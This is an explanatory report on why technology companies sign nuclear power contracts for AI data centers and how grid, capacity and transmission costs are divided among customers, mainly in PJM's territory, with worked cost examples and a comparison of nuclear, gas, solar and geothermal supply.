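# Why technology companies buy nuclear power for AI data centers, and who pays for the grid they need

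## How data centers get electricity and how its cost is divided

Data centers are buildings full of computers, and many of the newest train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest draw a gigawatt of power or more around the clock. To supply them, technology companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have signed 15- to 20-year contracts to buy electricity from nuclear plants, paid for work to expand reactors or reopen closed ones, and in some cases placed data centers beside the plants. Utilities, regulators, power companies and consumer advocates in the United States disagree about who should pay for the generation, power lines and backup that data centers require. The disagreement has gone furthest in the territory of PJM, which runs the grid and the power market for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C.

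### The size of the demand

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a customer draws electricity, and energy, measured in watt-hours, is the total amount drawn over time. A gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) is roughly the output of one large reactor, or enough for about 800,000 homes, according to Bloomberg's *PJM Sees Major Power Shortfall Over Next Decade Amid Data Center Boom* (2026). A data center that drew a steady gigawatt for a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

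US data centers used an estimated 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers model this figure from the number of servers and chips that manufacturers ship, how much power each one draws and how long it stays in service, then add cooling and other overhead. Their central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8 percent of US electricity. The range is 521 to 843 TWh (9.5 to 15.3 percent), but its ends assume that every uncertain factor pushes electricity use in the same direction. The most important factor is how hard the machines that answer users' requests will work. A higher assumption about this alone raises the estimate by about 20 percent.

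Spread over a year, 649 TWh is an average draw of 74 GW. Developers ask utilities for much more than that because they want spare equipment and room for maintenance. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use around 50 percent of the grid capacity they request, which would bring the connections needed in 2030 to 148 GW. Figures for data center demand can therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on whether they count average draw or requested connections.

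In a May review of its forecasts, PJM (2026) reported that data centers drew about 8.2 GW at the July 2025 peak in the four utility zones whose records it could publish. About 5.6 GW of that was in the zone of Dominion, the main utility in Virginia, and 1.7 GW was in the zone of American Electric Power, which covers much of Ohio. Several other zones supplied no records, so the true total was somewhat higher. PJM's forecast for the four zones, made earlier in 2025, was about 8 percent too low. This is mild evidence that grid planners don't always overstate data center demand, though one year's error is a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasts for 2030.

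In January PJM (2026) projected that its summer peak demand would rise from 156 GW in 2026 to 222 GW in 2036. The record at the time was 165 GW, set in 2006. According to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report by Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) for New Jersey's utility regulator, PJM attributed about 30 of the 32 GW of growth it expected between 2024 and 2030 to data centers.

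### From the plant to the bill

A power plant feeds electricity into high-voltage transmission lines, which carry it over long distances. Near its destination, a substation lowers the voltage and passes the power to distribution lines, the overhead wires and buried cables that serve homes and shops. A very large data center usually skips that last stage and connects to the high-voltage network through its own substation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates US interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. Its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) proposes to define a "large load" as any new business customer at a single site that draws at least 50 megawatts (MW; 1,000 MW is one gigawatt) and connects at more than 69,000 volts.

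An electricity bill covers four costs, though it may not list them separately. The energy charge pays for each megawatt-hour the customer uses. The capacity charge pays power plants to be ready when demand is highest. Transmission charges pay for the high-voltage network, and distribution charges pay for the local wires.

Energy is the easiest cost to assign because a meter measures how much each customer uses. The cost of power lines hardly changes from hour to hour, so a utility has to spread it among customers by some rule. Usually, the owner adds up the annual cost of its lines, including a return to investors, and divides the total by its customers' demand. If the lines cost $100 million a year and customers draw 1,000 MW at the peak, they pay $100,000 per megawatt for the year.

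### Regulated states and market states

How the cost of a power plant reaches customers depends on the state. In a regulated state, one utility owns the plants and the wires and has a monopoly on sales in its area. A state commission reviews the utility's spending and lets it recover approved costs, plus a profit, through customers' rates. If a new plant costs more than planned and the commission accepts the extra spending, customers pay for it. According to the law firm Balch & Bingham (2026), large customers in these states commonly buy generation, transmission and retail supply as a bundle under one state-approved tariff.

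In a market state, companies that own power plants compete to sell their output, and they keep the profits and bear the losses. New Jersey adopted this system with a 1999 law that made utilities separate their generation business from their power lines. A household there can choose its power supplier or take the default service, for which the local utility buys power at auction. Either way, Lahvis and colleagues write, New Jersey's customers are fully exposed to prices in PJM's markets.

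In a market state, a technology company can often sign directly with the owner of a reactor, and its demand can raise the market price for every other buyer. In a regulated state, it usually has to buy through the utility, and the main risk to other customers is sharing the cost of what the utility builds to serve it. PJM contains both kinds of state. Virginia, which has the most data center demand in the region, still has a utility that owns its power plants.

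### What FERC decides and what the states decide

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales (sales to companies that resell the power), so PJM's market rules and transmission charges need FERC's approval. The act leaves retail sales, local distribution, and the choice and siting of power plants to the states. States also decide which companies may sell power to a data center, and how to divide a utility's FERC-approved transmission costs among households, shops and data centers.

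Two court cases show the limit of state power over wholesale electricity prices. In 2011 New Jersey, worried about shortages, ordered its utilities to sign 15-year contracts for 2,000 MW of new capacity at fixed prices. The plants had to sell into PJM's auction, and the utilities' customers paid the difference if the auction price was lower than the fixed price and received it if the auction price was higher. A federal appeals court struck the program down in 2014 because it set a wholesale price, which only FERC may do. In 2016 the Supreme Court ruled the same way on a similar program in Maryland.

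In the other case, Tri-State, a wholesale power supplier in the Mountain West, asked FERC to approve special terms for data centers and other very large customers, including minimum levels of retail demand. FERC refused in 2025, holding that it may not regulate retail sales however strongly they affect wholesale prices, according to the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson's *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections*.

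### Capacity

Capacity is the ability to produce power when the system is most strained. PJM pays for it separately because energy sales alone may not cover the cost of keeping enough plants available, especially those that run only in the most strained hours of the year. A plant earns credit only for what PJM expects it to deliver in those hours. For the year starting in June 2027, for example, a battery that can discharge 100 MW for eight hours counts as 70 MW.

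PJM buys capacity in auctions designed to be held three years ahead, though recent ones have been late. Its planners forecast peak demand for the year in question and add a reserve, recently 20 percent, meant to limit forced blackouts to about one every ten years. PJM then accepts the cheapest offers from power plants and other suppliers until it reaches that target or runs out of offers. In an area without transmission bottlenecks, every accepted supplier receives the same price, which has risen more than tenfold since the auction for 2024–25. The companies that serve retail customers pay for the capacity according to those customers' demand and pass the cost on to them.

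Because the auction relies on a forecast, customers can pay for capacity to serve data centers that do not exist yet, so PJM has tightened its rules. Only projects with a firm commitment, such as a signed construction agreement, now count toward the auction, according to *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026), a presentation by one of PJM's planners. The planners also assume that a data center takes at least three years after opening to reach full demand and then uses 70 percent of its final capacity, unless its utility can justify another figure. Partly because of the new rules, PJM's January 2026 forecast for the summer of 2028 was 4.4 GW lower than the forecast made a year earlier.

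### Contracts, co-location and behind-the-meter generation

A data center can be a customer of the local utility. Amazon is developing a large campus this way in the territory of PECO, the Philadelphia utility, and has guaranteed PECO a minimum contribution to the cost of its transmission lines. A company that wants a link to a particular power plant has other choices.

The loosest link between a data center and a power plant is a power purchase agreement with a distant plant. Suppose a company runs a 100 MW data center in Ohio and agrees to pay $80 per megawatt-hour for 100 MW of a reactor's output in Illinois. Under a common version, a contract for differences, the reactor's owner still sells its power into the market. When the market price is $50, the company pays the owner the $30 difference. When the price is $100, the owner pays the company $20. Both have swapped a changing price for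 a steady one, and the company can usually claim the reactor's carbon-free output as its own.

The data center in Ohio draws its power from the grid, where energy from all the plants mixes. The contract does not send it the reactor's electrons, because electrons in an alternating-current line only shift back and forth in place while energy passes along the network. If the reactor stops to refuel, the computers keep running, and if a storm cuts the lines in Ohio, the reactor cannot supply them. The data center still needs transmission and capacity, and the contract by itself does not remove the charge for either.

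In co-location, a data center physically connects on the power plant's side of the point where the plant joins the grid, so power can reach it without crossing the transmission network. Talen Energy, the owner of the 2,520 MW Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, planned to supply up to 480 MW to a data center this way, which would have left about 2,040 MW for the grid. FERC rejected the revised grid connection agreement in November 2024 and a year later ordered PJM to write rules for such arrangements, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *The Grid Supporting the Cloud*.

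With behind-the-meter generation, the generator is on the customer's side of the utility meter. For example, a 300 MW data center might have 200 MW of gas turbines on its own grounds. While the turbines run, the utility's meter registers 100 MW, and if grid charges are based on that reading, the data center pays for power lines as a 100 MW customer. If the turbines fail, it may need all 300 MW from the grid. The research firm Cleanview found that a third of planned data centers are behind the meter, most of them with gas, according to E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. People in the industry often call co-located data centers "behind the meter" too, but a co-located data center shares a power plant's connection to the grid, while a data center with its own turbines has a customer's connection.

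### Cost causation

Regulators judge all these arrangements by cost causation, the principle that customers should pay the costs they cause. FERC requires transmission and wholesale rates to reflect, to some degree, the "costs actually caused by the customer" who pays them, and each customer's share to be at least roughly in line with its benefits. This wording leaves room for argument, as the division of costs in the earlier example shows.

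Suppose a 200 MW data center connects to a grid whose lines cost $100 million a year and serve 1,000 MW. If it needs new lines costing $10 million a year, the annual rate falls from $100,000 to about $92,000 per megawatt, and the other customers save money. If it needs new lines costing $40 million a year, the rate rises to about $117,000. The data center then pays about $23 million a year, and the other customers pay nearly $17 million more than before. That increase is a cost shift, a cost that one group of customers causes and another pays.

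The calculation is simple only because the example assumes that the data center caused the whole $40 million. The cost of a substation that serves one campus clearly belongs to that campus. But a new high-voltage line might also relieve a bottleneck for a nearby city or replace equipment that was due for retirement, and engineers and lawyers can reasonably disagree about how much of its cost the data center caused. Capacity costs are even harder to assign, because when new demand raises the auction price, other customers pay more for plants that were already running, and there is no new equipment whose cost a regulator could assign.

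## Why technology companies want nuclear power

People argue over costs partly because technology companies can and will pay more for electricity than almost anyone else. Several of them are spending the extra money on nuclear power. In October 2026 Google agreed to buy the additional output from upgrades to 11 reactors that Constellation Energy, the largest US nuclear operator, runs in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. In *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, Corio (2026) argued for Google that the power is carbon-free and available at every hour, that it will arrive years sooner than power from a new reactor, and that other customers will bear none of the cost. Buyers and sellers elsewhere add that a long contract steadies the price and that the public supports nuclear plants.

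### Output around the clock

According to *The AI Power Surge*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, owners run data centers like factories or refineries, operating day and night as close to full capacity as they can to get the most from the capital they have invested. A reactor can run for up to two years between refuelings, while a solar farm produces nothing at night. When Constellation agreed in 2024 to reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and sell its output to Microsoft, its chief executive, Joe Dominguez, called nuclear plants "the only energy sources that can consistently deliver" carbon-free power every hour of every day. The reactor ran at full output 96.3 percent of the time in its last year before closing in 2019.

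Like reactors, geothermal plants run day and night without burning fuel, and Google buys power from them too. A reactor's output also doesn't exactly match a data center's demand. The research group Epoch AI assumes, from an average of four estimates, that AI data centers use 71 percent of their computing capacity over a year. With cooling and other overhead, a site with one gigawatt of computing equipment would draw about 810 MW on average. A one-gigawatt reactor supplying that site would send nearly a fifth of its output elsewhere, and the site would need another supplier whenever the reactor stopped.

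The grid smooths out both mismatches, so a company that buys from a distant nuclear plant benefits mainly by being able to claim carbon-free power at night. The value of that claim depends on how emissions are counted.

### Matching by the year or by the hour

Suppose a data center draws a steady 100 MW, or 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day, and its owner buys the whole output of a solar farm that produces 300 MW for only eight hours a day. The farm also produces 2,400 MWh a day, so under annual matching, which compares the totals for the year, the company can report that it runs on 100 percent carbon-free electricity. Under hourly matching, it can count only the 100 MW it uses in each sunny hour, which comes to 800 MWh a day, or 33 percent. A 100 MW reactor that stopped for a month every two years would cover about 96 percent of the data center's use on average under either method.

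Many companies report their emissions under the rules of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard-setting body. Those rules let a company lower its reported emissions by buying certificates, each representing one MWh of carbon-free generation. According to GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*, a certificate can in practice come from any hour of the same year and from anywhere in a market as large as the United States and Canada together. The organization has proposed that large companies match their purchases to their electricity use hour by hour, with power from a region that could plausibly deliver it to them. It argues that this would raise the value of clean power when and where it is scarce, and so reward storage and round-the-clock plants. It also acknowledges research in which annual matching cut emissions at lower cost in some settings.

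The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses, and GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports low support for the proposal for hourly matching, especially among companies and industry groups. Many respondents feared that it would discourage voluntary purchases of clean power. Others wanted to go further and let companies claim only newer projects. In July 2026 the organization's board sent the matter back for more work on several approaches.

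If annual matching remains in place, a company can meet its climate pledge with cheap solar power from another state, so the pledge gives it little reason to pay more for nuclear power. Hourly matching would make a reactor's nighttime output valuable.

The two methods can give very different results, as Google's figures show. Google has matched all its electricity use with renewable purchases for nine years running, according to *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026). By its stricter hourly measure, its data centers ran on 65 percent carbon-free electricity in 2025, down from 66 percent the year before, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). Those data centers used 38 percent more electricity than in 2024, so their carbon-free supply must have grown by more than a third, slightly less than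 their electricity use.

Certificates can hide much of the emissions from the electricity a company buys. Microsoft's reported emissions from purchased electricity rose 945 percent between 2024 and 2025, while its electricity consumption rose 24 percent, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026). Much of the increase in reported emissions occurred because Microsoft chose to rely less on certificates from existing projects, which don't necessarily lead anyone to build new ones.

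Some companies are reconsidering their climate pledges. Microsoft has discussed delaying or dropping its 2030 target of matching its electricity use hour by hour, according to *Microsoft in Talks to Ax Energy Pledge Amid Data Center Boom* (Bloomberg, 2026), though a spokesperson told Reuters (2026) that the company was still looking for ways to keep it. Meta is reconsidering its 2030 climate goal after its emissions rose 45 percent, according to *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (Barrett, 2026). Climate is still a motive, since a company indifferent to carbon would have little reason to pay extra for nuclear power when it could buy gas. But it is a weaker guarantee of future nuclear contracts than it seemed in 2024.

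### Speed

The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Five sites of a gigawatt or more were due to open in 2026, and xAI aimed to bring one in Memphis to that size within 12 months (Quartz, 2026). Power lines and substations take longer, and Brandt lists "long waits to connect to the grid" among the obstacles to Google's climate goals.

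Whether nuclear power shortens the wait depends on the kind of deal. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States already has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble delivering it to them. If that is right, a contract with a distant reactor does not help a campus waiting for a substation. Co-location can help because the data center shares the plant's existing connection, and this is a large part of its appeal.

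Google calls its upgrades fast, meaning faster than building a new reactor. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Google, Constellation Nuclear Deal Adds Capacity to Mid-Atlantic Grid* that the first new output could arrive in 2028, and Corio expects all 890 MW before the end of 2032. That is still slow for a data center, but a contract may save time indirectly. Krishnan reports that Google presented the deal as a response to PJM's "Bring Your Own Power" framework for large new customers. If regulators come to favor customers who add supply, a signed contract could be valuable long before the power is delivered.

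### A fixed price, and what buyers can afford

A 20-year contract also protects the buyer from swings in the price of gas, which often sets the market price of electricity. S&P Global's analysts count this among Google's business reasons for buying clean power. The protection matters less to a data center than to most large users of electricity, because electricity is a small part of a data center's costs.

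Epoch AI has modeled the yearly cost of a data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity makes up about $590 million of a total of roughly $8.5 billion, so doubling the price of power would raise the owner's total costs by only 7 percent. The steady price probably matters more to the seller than to the buyer. Corio writes that Google's contract gives Constellation the certainty about revenue that it needs to invest in the upgrades.

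The same arithmetic explains why these companies can outbid other customers. A one-gigawatt data center running steadily uses 8.76 million MWh a year, so if nuclear power cost $30 per MWh more than the alternative, the premium would be about $263 million a year.

The yearly cost of the site itself is far larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of building it at about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The hardware lasts only a few years, so the owner has to recover its cost quickly. At the rates in Epoch AI's yearly model, which allow for financing, the owner must recover about 24 percent of the hardware cost and 13 percent of the rest each year, or around $9 billion in total. The nuclear premium would add about 3 percent to that.

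*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reported estimates of the building cost ranging from $35 billion per gigawatt, by the brokerage Bernstein, to $50–60 billion, by the chipmaker Nvidia. The annual cost depends about as much on how long the hardware lasts. Epoch AI's total of $8.5 billion a year, which also includes running costs, falls to $7 billion if the hardware lasts seven years and rises to $13 billion if it lasts three. The premium is between 2 and 4 percent of the total across that range.

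Other customers would find an extra $30 per MWh harder to absorb. A household that uses 10.8 MWh a year, about the US average, would pay $324 more. An aluminum smelter, which needs about 14 MWh for each ton of metal, would pay an extra $420 per ton and might lose its customers to smelters abroad.

Delay costs a data center much more than expensive power does. If a finished one-gigawatt site sat idle for a month because it had no electricity, its owner would lose about $660 million in chips, buildings and other fixed costs, as much as it would pay in premiums over two and a half years. A company that saw the delay coming could postpone buying the chips and lose less. The example mostly shows why buyers will pay for power that comes soon, which is at least as good a reason to buy a gas turbine as a reactor. It doesn't show what they actually pay, because a buyer who can afford a premium still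 bargains. The contract also outlasts the chips, which the owner would probably replace several times in 20 years.

### Public acceptance

When Constellation announced the Three Mile Island deal, it cited a statewide poll in which Pennsylvanians favored reopening the reactor by more than two to one and 70 percent supported the continued use of nuclear energy. That support is striking because the worst accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power destroyed the core of the neighboring reactor in 1979. However, Constellation chose to publish the poll, and people may view a reopened power plant differently from the data centers that buy its output.

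Technology companies now appeal at least as much to jobs and electricity bills. Corio counts about 4,400 existing jobs and 7,200 construction jobs that the upgrades will support. Microsoft promises to "pay our way" so that its data centers do not raise other customers' electricity prices. A nuclear contract supports that claim much more if it adds power to the grid than if it only reserves the output of a plant that would have run anyway.

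### Nuclear compared with gas, solar and geothermal

Few companies publish what they pay for power, so comparisons usually rely on levelized cost, the average price per MWh that a plant must earn over its life to cover construction, fuel, operation and a return to investors. The ranges below are the investment bank Lazard's June 2025 estimates for new plants, excluding subsidies.

| Source | Delivery | Cost per MWh | Carbon | Reliability |
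|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded reactors | 2028 to 2032 (Google and Constellation) | about $60 before fuel and operation | none in operation | day and night, with a stop every 18 to 24 months |
| New reactors | 2030 to 2035 (Google and Kairos Power) | $141–220 | none in operation | the same in principle, but new designs have no track record |
| Gas turbines (efficient combined-cycle plants) | several years for the largest turbines, sooner for small ones | $48–109 | about 0.4 tons of CO2 per MWh | any hour, if the fuel arrives |
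| Solar with batteries | often one to three years, once it has a grid connection | $50–131 | none in operation | daytime and a few hours after |
| Geothermal | 2028 to 2030 (Google in Nevada) | $66–109 | little | day and night |

The figure for upgraded reactors is a rough calculation from the terms of Google's deal. Constellation will spend more than $4.3 billion to add 890 MW. If it recovers that over 20 years with an 8 percent return, and the reactors run 92 percent of the time, the cost is about $61 per MWh before fuel and operation. Tax credits would lower it. By this estimate, an upgrade costs well under half as much as a new reactor, which helps explain why buyers have turned to old plants first. But the supply of old plants is limited. The United States is trying to reopen three closed ones, according to Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity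 demand* (2026).

Solar with batteries looks cheap in the table partly because Lazard's plants include only a few hours of storage. Google has agreed to buy the output of the first two phases of a solar project in Arkansas that will eventually have about 2.5 GW of panels and 2.9 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries, S&P Global reports. The batteries could hold a little over an hour of the panels' full output. Running a one-gigawatt data center through the sixteen dark hours in the earlier example would take 16 GWh of storage, and a run of cloudy winter days would take more. A company can get carbon-free power for most hours from solar, wind and batteries, but covering the last few hours that way is expensive, which gives a reactor or a geothermal plant the advantage for those hours.

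Geothermal is the closest alternative to nuclear. It runs day and night and costs less than a new reactor, but its projects are still small. Google's two Nevada agreements cover 150 MW and 115 MW, together less than a third of the output it will get from the reactor upgrades. Today's projects are mostly in the West, where hot rock lies close to the surface, while many of the data centers are in Virginia and Ohio.

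### Why buyers of nuclear power also build gas

Gas power is faster to deliver than nuclear power, which can decide the choice for a company that loses hundreds of millions of dollars a month when a site stands idle. Gas turbines also have waiting lists, and by the end of 2025 GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, had orders and reservations stretching into 2029. But a developer can often get smaller turbines or engines sooner and install them on the data center's own land without waiting for a grid connection.

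Microsoft, which says that it matches all its electricity use with renewable purchases, is developing at least two data centers that will run on gas, in Texas and West Virginia. Annual matching allows this because the renewable power Microsoft buys can be generated elsewhere. Melanie Nakagawa, the company's chief sustainability officer, told Axios that Microsoft balances its climate goals against reliability and the need to bring power online quickly. S&P Global (2026) reports that about half of the carbon-free capacity Microsoft has contracted is still in planning, which prolongs its reliance on fuel-burning plants. A one-gigawatt data center that ran all year on efficient gas turbines would emit about 3.5 million tons of carbon dioxide.

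Some developers sell gas and nuclear power together. Blue Energy, a startup, plans to supply a data center in Victoria, Texas, with 1 GW from two gas turbines and later add up to 1.5 GW from small reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Blue Energy, GE Vernova take gas-plus-nuclear collaboration to next stage* (2026). Patel (2026), in *Blue Energy, GE Vernova Advance 'Gas Bridge' Model to Unlock Nuclear Finance*, describes the model as a way to reduce the risk of financing the reactors, presumably because the gas plant would earn money during their construction. The word "bridge" may be misleading, because the developers count the gas in the finished plant's 2.5 GW and so do not appear to plan to retire it when the reactors start. They also won't make a final investment decision until 2027, and if the reactors are never built, the data center will have only the gas plant.

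### Reactors that arrive late or stop

Sceptics say new reactors will come too late for the data centers that justify them. The small reactor design in the Texas plan has not yet run anywhere. The first unit is under construction at Darlington in Canada, and its owner expects to finish it by the end of the decade. Google's agreement with Kairos Power covers 500 MW in Tennessee between 2030 and 2035. A data center that opened in 2026 might have replaced its chips before any of that power reached the grid.

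Technology companies are responding partly by buying power from old reactors first and partly by betting that demand will keep growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Smith and colleagues expect US data centers to use more than three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024. If demand continues to grow after that, a reactor that opens in 2033 will have customers, though it will open too late for those that are short of power now. If it doesn't, the companies will have signed contracts for power they no longer need.

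Reactors do shut down. They close for refueling every 18 to 24 months, usually for about a month, and occasionally a fault shuts one without warning. This is a small problem for a company that buys from many reactors through the grid. Google's 890 MW will come from 11 reactors, about 80 MW from each on average, and their operator can refuel them at different times. A data center drawing all its power from a neighboring plant with one reactor would lose its whole supply at once and need a full replacement from the grid or its own generators. Gas plants also fail, and they made up most of the capacity that broke down in PJM during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022.

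### Flexible data centers

A more basic objection is that data centers need less firm power than their owners claim. Because planners build for the peak, the grid has spare capacity in most other hours. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University, estimated that US grids could take on 76 GW of new demand without new power plants if the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of the electricity they could use in a year. That reduction equals 22 hours of complete shutdown, though in practice the cuts would be partial and spread over more hours. The 76 GW is about the average draw Smith and colleagues expect from all US data centers in 2030. The estimate leaves out the limits of individual power lines, so the true figure for any one place could be much lower.

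Cuts on this scale would be cheap. By Epoch AI's figures, a one-gigawatt site costs its owner about $900,000 an hour apart from electricity, so 22 idle hours a year would waste about $20 million, less than a tenth of the $263 million nuclear premium. The computers also don't all have to stop at once. An operator can pause training a model and resume it later, move work to another region or switch to batteries. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 AI chips by 25 percent for three hours while demand on the local grid was high. The same year, Google agreed with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce some of its AI work when the grid is strained.

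These trials are small next to a gigawatt campus, which holds hundreds of thousands of chips, and some work is harder to move. Chatbot queries can't be delayed until a heat wave ends, because customers expect an answer right away. An operator that rents out chips may also have promised its tenants that the chips will always be on. But the cuts could cost several times the estimated $20 million and still be cheaper than the $263 million alternative.

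Flexibility replaces only part of what a reactor offers, though. A data center that shuts down for 22 hours a year still needs power for the other 8,738 hours, and without a carbon-free supply, much of that power will come from gas. Flexibility is a strong alternative for a company that wants a grid connection sooner, but not for one that wants to match its consumption with carbon-free power hour by hour.

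## Four positions on who should pay

Nearly everyone in this dispute now says that data centers should pay their own way. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) describe an emerging consensus on the point in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, written for Brookings, a think tank whose donors include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The consensus is limited, because people disagree about what paying their own way covers. It could mean only the power and wires that a data center orders, or also the higher prices, financial risks and pollution that other people bear.

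### Private contracts that pay for new supply

Technology companies and reactor owners argue that their contracts bring private money into power plants that benefit every customer. By this reasoning, Google's 20-year contract gives Constellation the certainty it needs to upgrade its reactors, and the extra 890 MW should hold down prices for everyone on the PJM grid.

Google makes a similar argument in Georgia, a regulated state, where it has agreed with the utility Georgia Power to support upgrades to four reactor units. Corio expects the deal to benefit other customers by about $900 million, through new capacity and lower energy costs across the system. Google says its contracts will add more than 1.5 GW of nuclear capacity through upgrades and the reopening of a reactor in Iowa. Amazon has also signed a 20-year contract with Constellation, and the Google and Amazon deals together support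 almost 1.1 GW of expansions, according to *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026).

Microsoft has made the broadest promise of this kind. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), it rejected the argument that the public should help pay for AI's electricity because AI will be so useful, calling it "both unfair and politically unrealistic." It said it would ask utilities and state commissions to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving it, and would keep paying for the transmission and substation work its data centers need. In the Midwestern power market, Microsoft has contracted to add 7.9 GW of generation, more than double what it uses there. If much of that is wind or solar, the comparison overstates how much Microsoft is adding, because those plants produce on average a third or less of their maximum output.

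The argument depends on the contracts causing additional investment. If Constellation would have upgraded its reactors anyway, Google has only claimed power that other customers would have received.

### Spreading fixed costs over more sales

Many utilities and some economists argue that data centers lower other customers' rates even without new contracts for generation, because a large new customer helps pay the fixed costs of power plants and lines.

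The consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics (E3) tested this for Amazon by comparing what individual data centers paid their utilities with what it cost to serve them. E3's *Tailored for Scale* (2025) found that the payments met or exceeded the cost. According to PG&E's *How data centers like Amazon's can lower electricity bills* (2026), a typical 100 MW Amazon data center was expected to yield a surplus of about $3.4 million in 2025, rising to $6.1 million by 2030. For a utility with 500,000 customers, the 2025 surplus would be worth about $7 per customer.

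Utilities and regulators make larger claims. PG&E, the main utility in northern California, has said that each additional gigawatt of data center demand may cut its customers' monthly bills by 1 to 2 percent in the long run, according to a memo that the data center developer CloudHQ published. The chairman of Georgia's utility commission has said that revenue from large customers made it possible to freeze Georgia Power's base rates for several years. In Mississippi, the utility Entergy is using investments from Amazon and other large customers to fund a $300 million program meant to halve power outages within five years, Power Magazine reports.

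This view is also an argument against data centers building their own power plants off the grid. E3 compares a grid-connected data center to an anchor tenant, the big store whose rent makes a shopping mall viable. The substation that a utility builds for the data center can also make the supply more reliable for nearby customers, who gain nothing from a data center with a private power plant.

E3's study tests whether individual facilities pay the full cost of serving them, so it doesn't capture their combined effect on prices. If twenty data centers together cause a shortage of capacity, each can pay the new market price in full and pass a test like E3's, while households pay the higher price too. CloudHQ's memo acknowledges another limit, that the savings can disappear when serving the new customer costs a lot compared with the system's current average.

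### New generation for new demand

PJM's market monitor and state consumer advocates base their position on PJM's existing shortage of capacity. Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, wants data centers to contract for their own generation or have PJM buy it for them in a separate auction. Bowring attributes 46 percent of the capacity charges in PJM's last four main auctions to data centers, according to Utility Dive. He argues that a separate purchase would protect other customers from paying for plants meant to serve data centers that may never open. Data centers would also get capacity they could count on.

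The effect on bills is easiest to see in market states. In June 2025 the default supply rate for households around Chicago rose by 3 cents to about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, adding $100 to $200 a year to most of their bills. *Ratepayer Protection Reality Part 1*, by RAP, a nonprofit that advises regulators, attributes the rise mainly to PJM's capacity auction. RAP also warns against blaming data centers alone. New power plants in PJM wait years for permits and grid connections, and hurried changes to the auction rules led to lawsuits and delays. Those problems would remain even if data centers supplied all their own power.

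Consumer advocates apply the same reasoning to power lines. In July 2026, advocates from five states told FERC that its order on large loads in PJM did not address who pays for network upgrades, the reinforcements the shared grid needs to serve new customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

Politicians of both parties have adopted parts of this position. In January 2026 the Trump administration and the governors of PJM's 13 states agreed on principles for more than $15 billion of new power plants, which data centers would pay for whether or not they used the power, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026). In June Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, announced standards under which data center developers would bear the full cost of new generation built for them. By July the White House was complaining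 that PJM had not carried out the January agreement.

### Average and incremental prices

Utilities that expect lower rates and advocates who fear higher ones can both be right, because the effect on rates depends on what the new supply costs, as it did for new power lines in the earlier example. Suppose a system serves 100 units of demand for $100, or $1.00 per unit, and a new customer adds 20 units. Regulators can charge everyone the new average cost, or they can charge the new customer the incremental cost, meaning the added cost of serving it.

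| | New supply costs $10 | New supply costs $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost for 120 units | $110 | $140 |
| Everyone pays the average | about $0.92 per unit; existing customers save about $8 | about $1.17 per unit; existing customers pay about $17 more |
| The newcomer pays its incremental cost | newcomer pays $0.50 per unit; existing customers still pay $1.00 | newcomer pays $2.00 per unit; existing customers still pay $1.00 |

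Incremental pricing gives the newcomer the whole saving when the new supply is cheap and protects existing customers when it is expensive. The two methods give the same result when the new supply costs $20, or $1.00 per unit. A regulator who always charged the newcomer the higher of the two prices would protect existing customers whether the new supply was cheap or expensive.

Utilities have used both methods. According to *Large Loads Interconnection Tariff Designs and State Actions* (2025), by the economic consulting firm Brattle, a standard tariff recovers "embedded costs," meaning the cost of the existing system. A special contract for one large customer is based mainly on incremental costs, sometimes with a discount to attract the business. Special contracts made sense when a state had spare power plants and wanted a factory. Now that demand is growing faster than supply, the incremental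 cost may be well above the average.

New supply is likely to be cheap where plants and lines have spare capacity, and expensive where the utility must build. A data center that agrees to cut its demand when the grid is most strained makes the cheap case more likely. But each new data center changes the conditions for the next. Suppose the first uses up the spare capacity, at a cost of $10, and a second of the same size needs a new plant costing $40. The total is now $150 for 140 units, or about $1.07 each. The first data center's owner can argue that it lowered the average price. The second's owner can reply that its data center would have been just as cheap to serve if it had arrived first, so the dispute is partly about whose demand counts as new.

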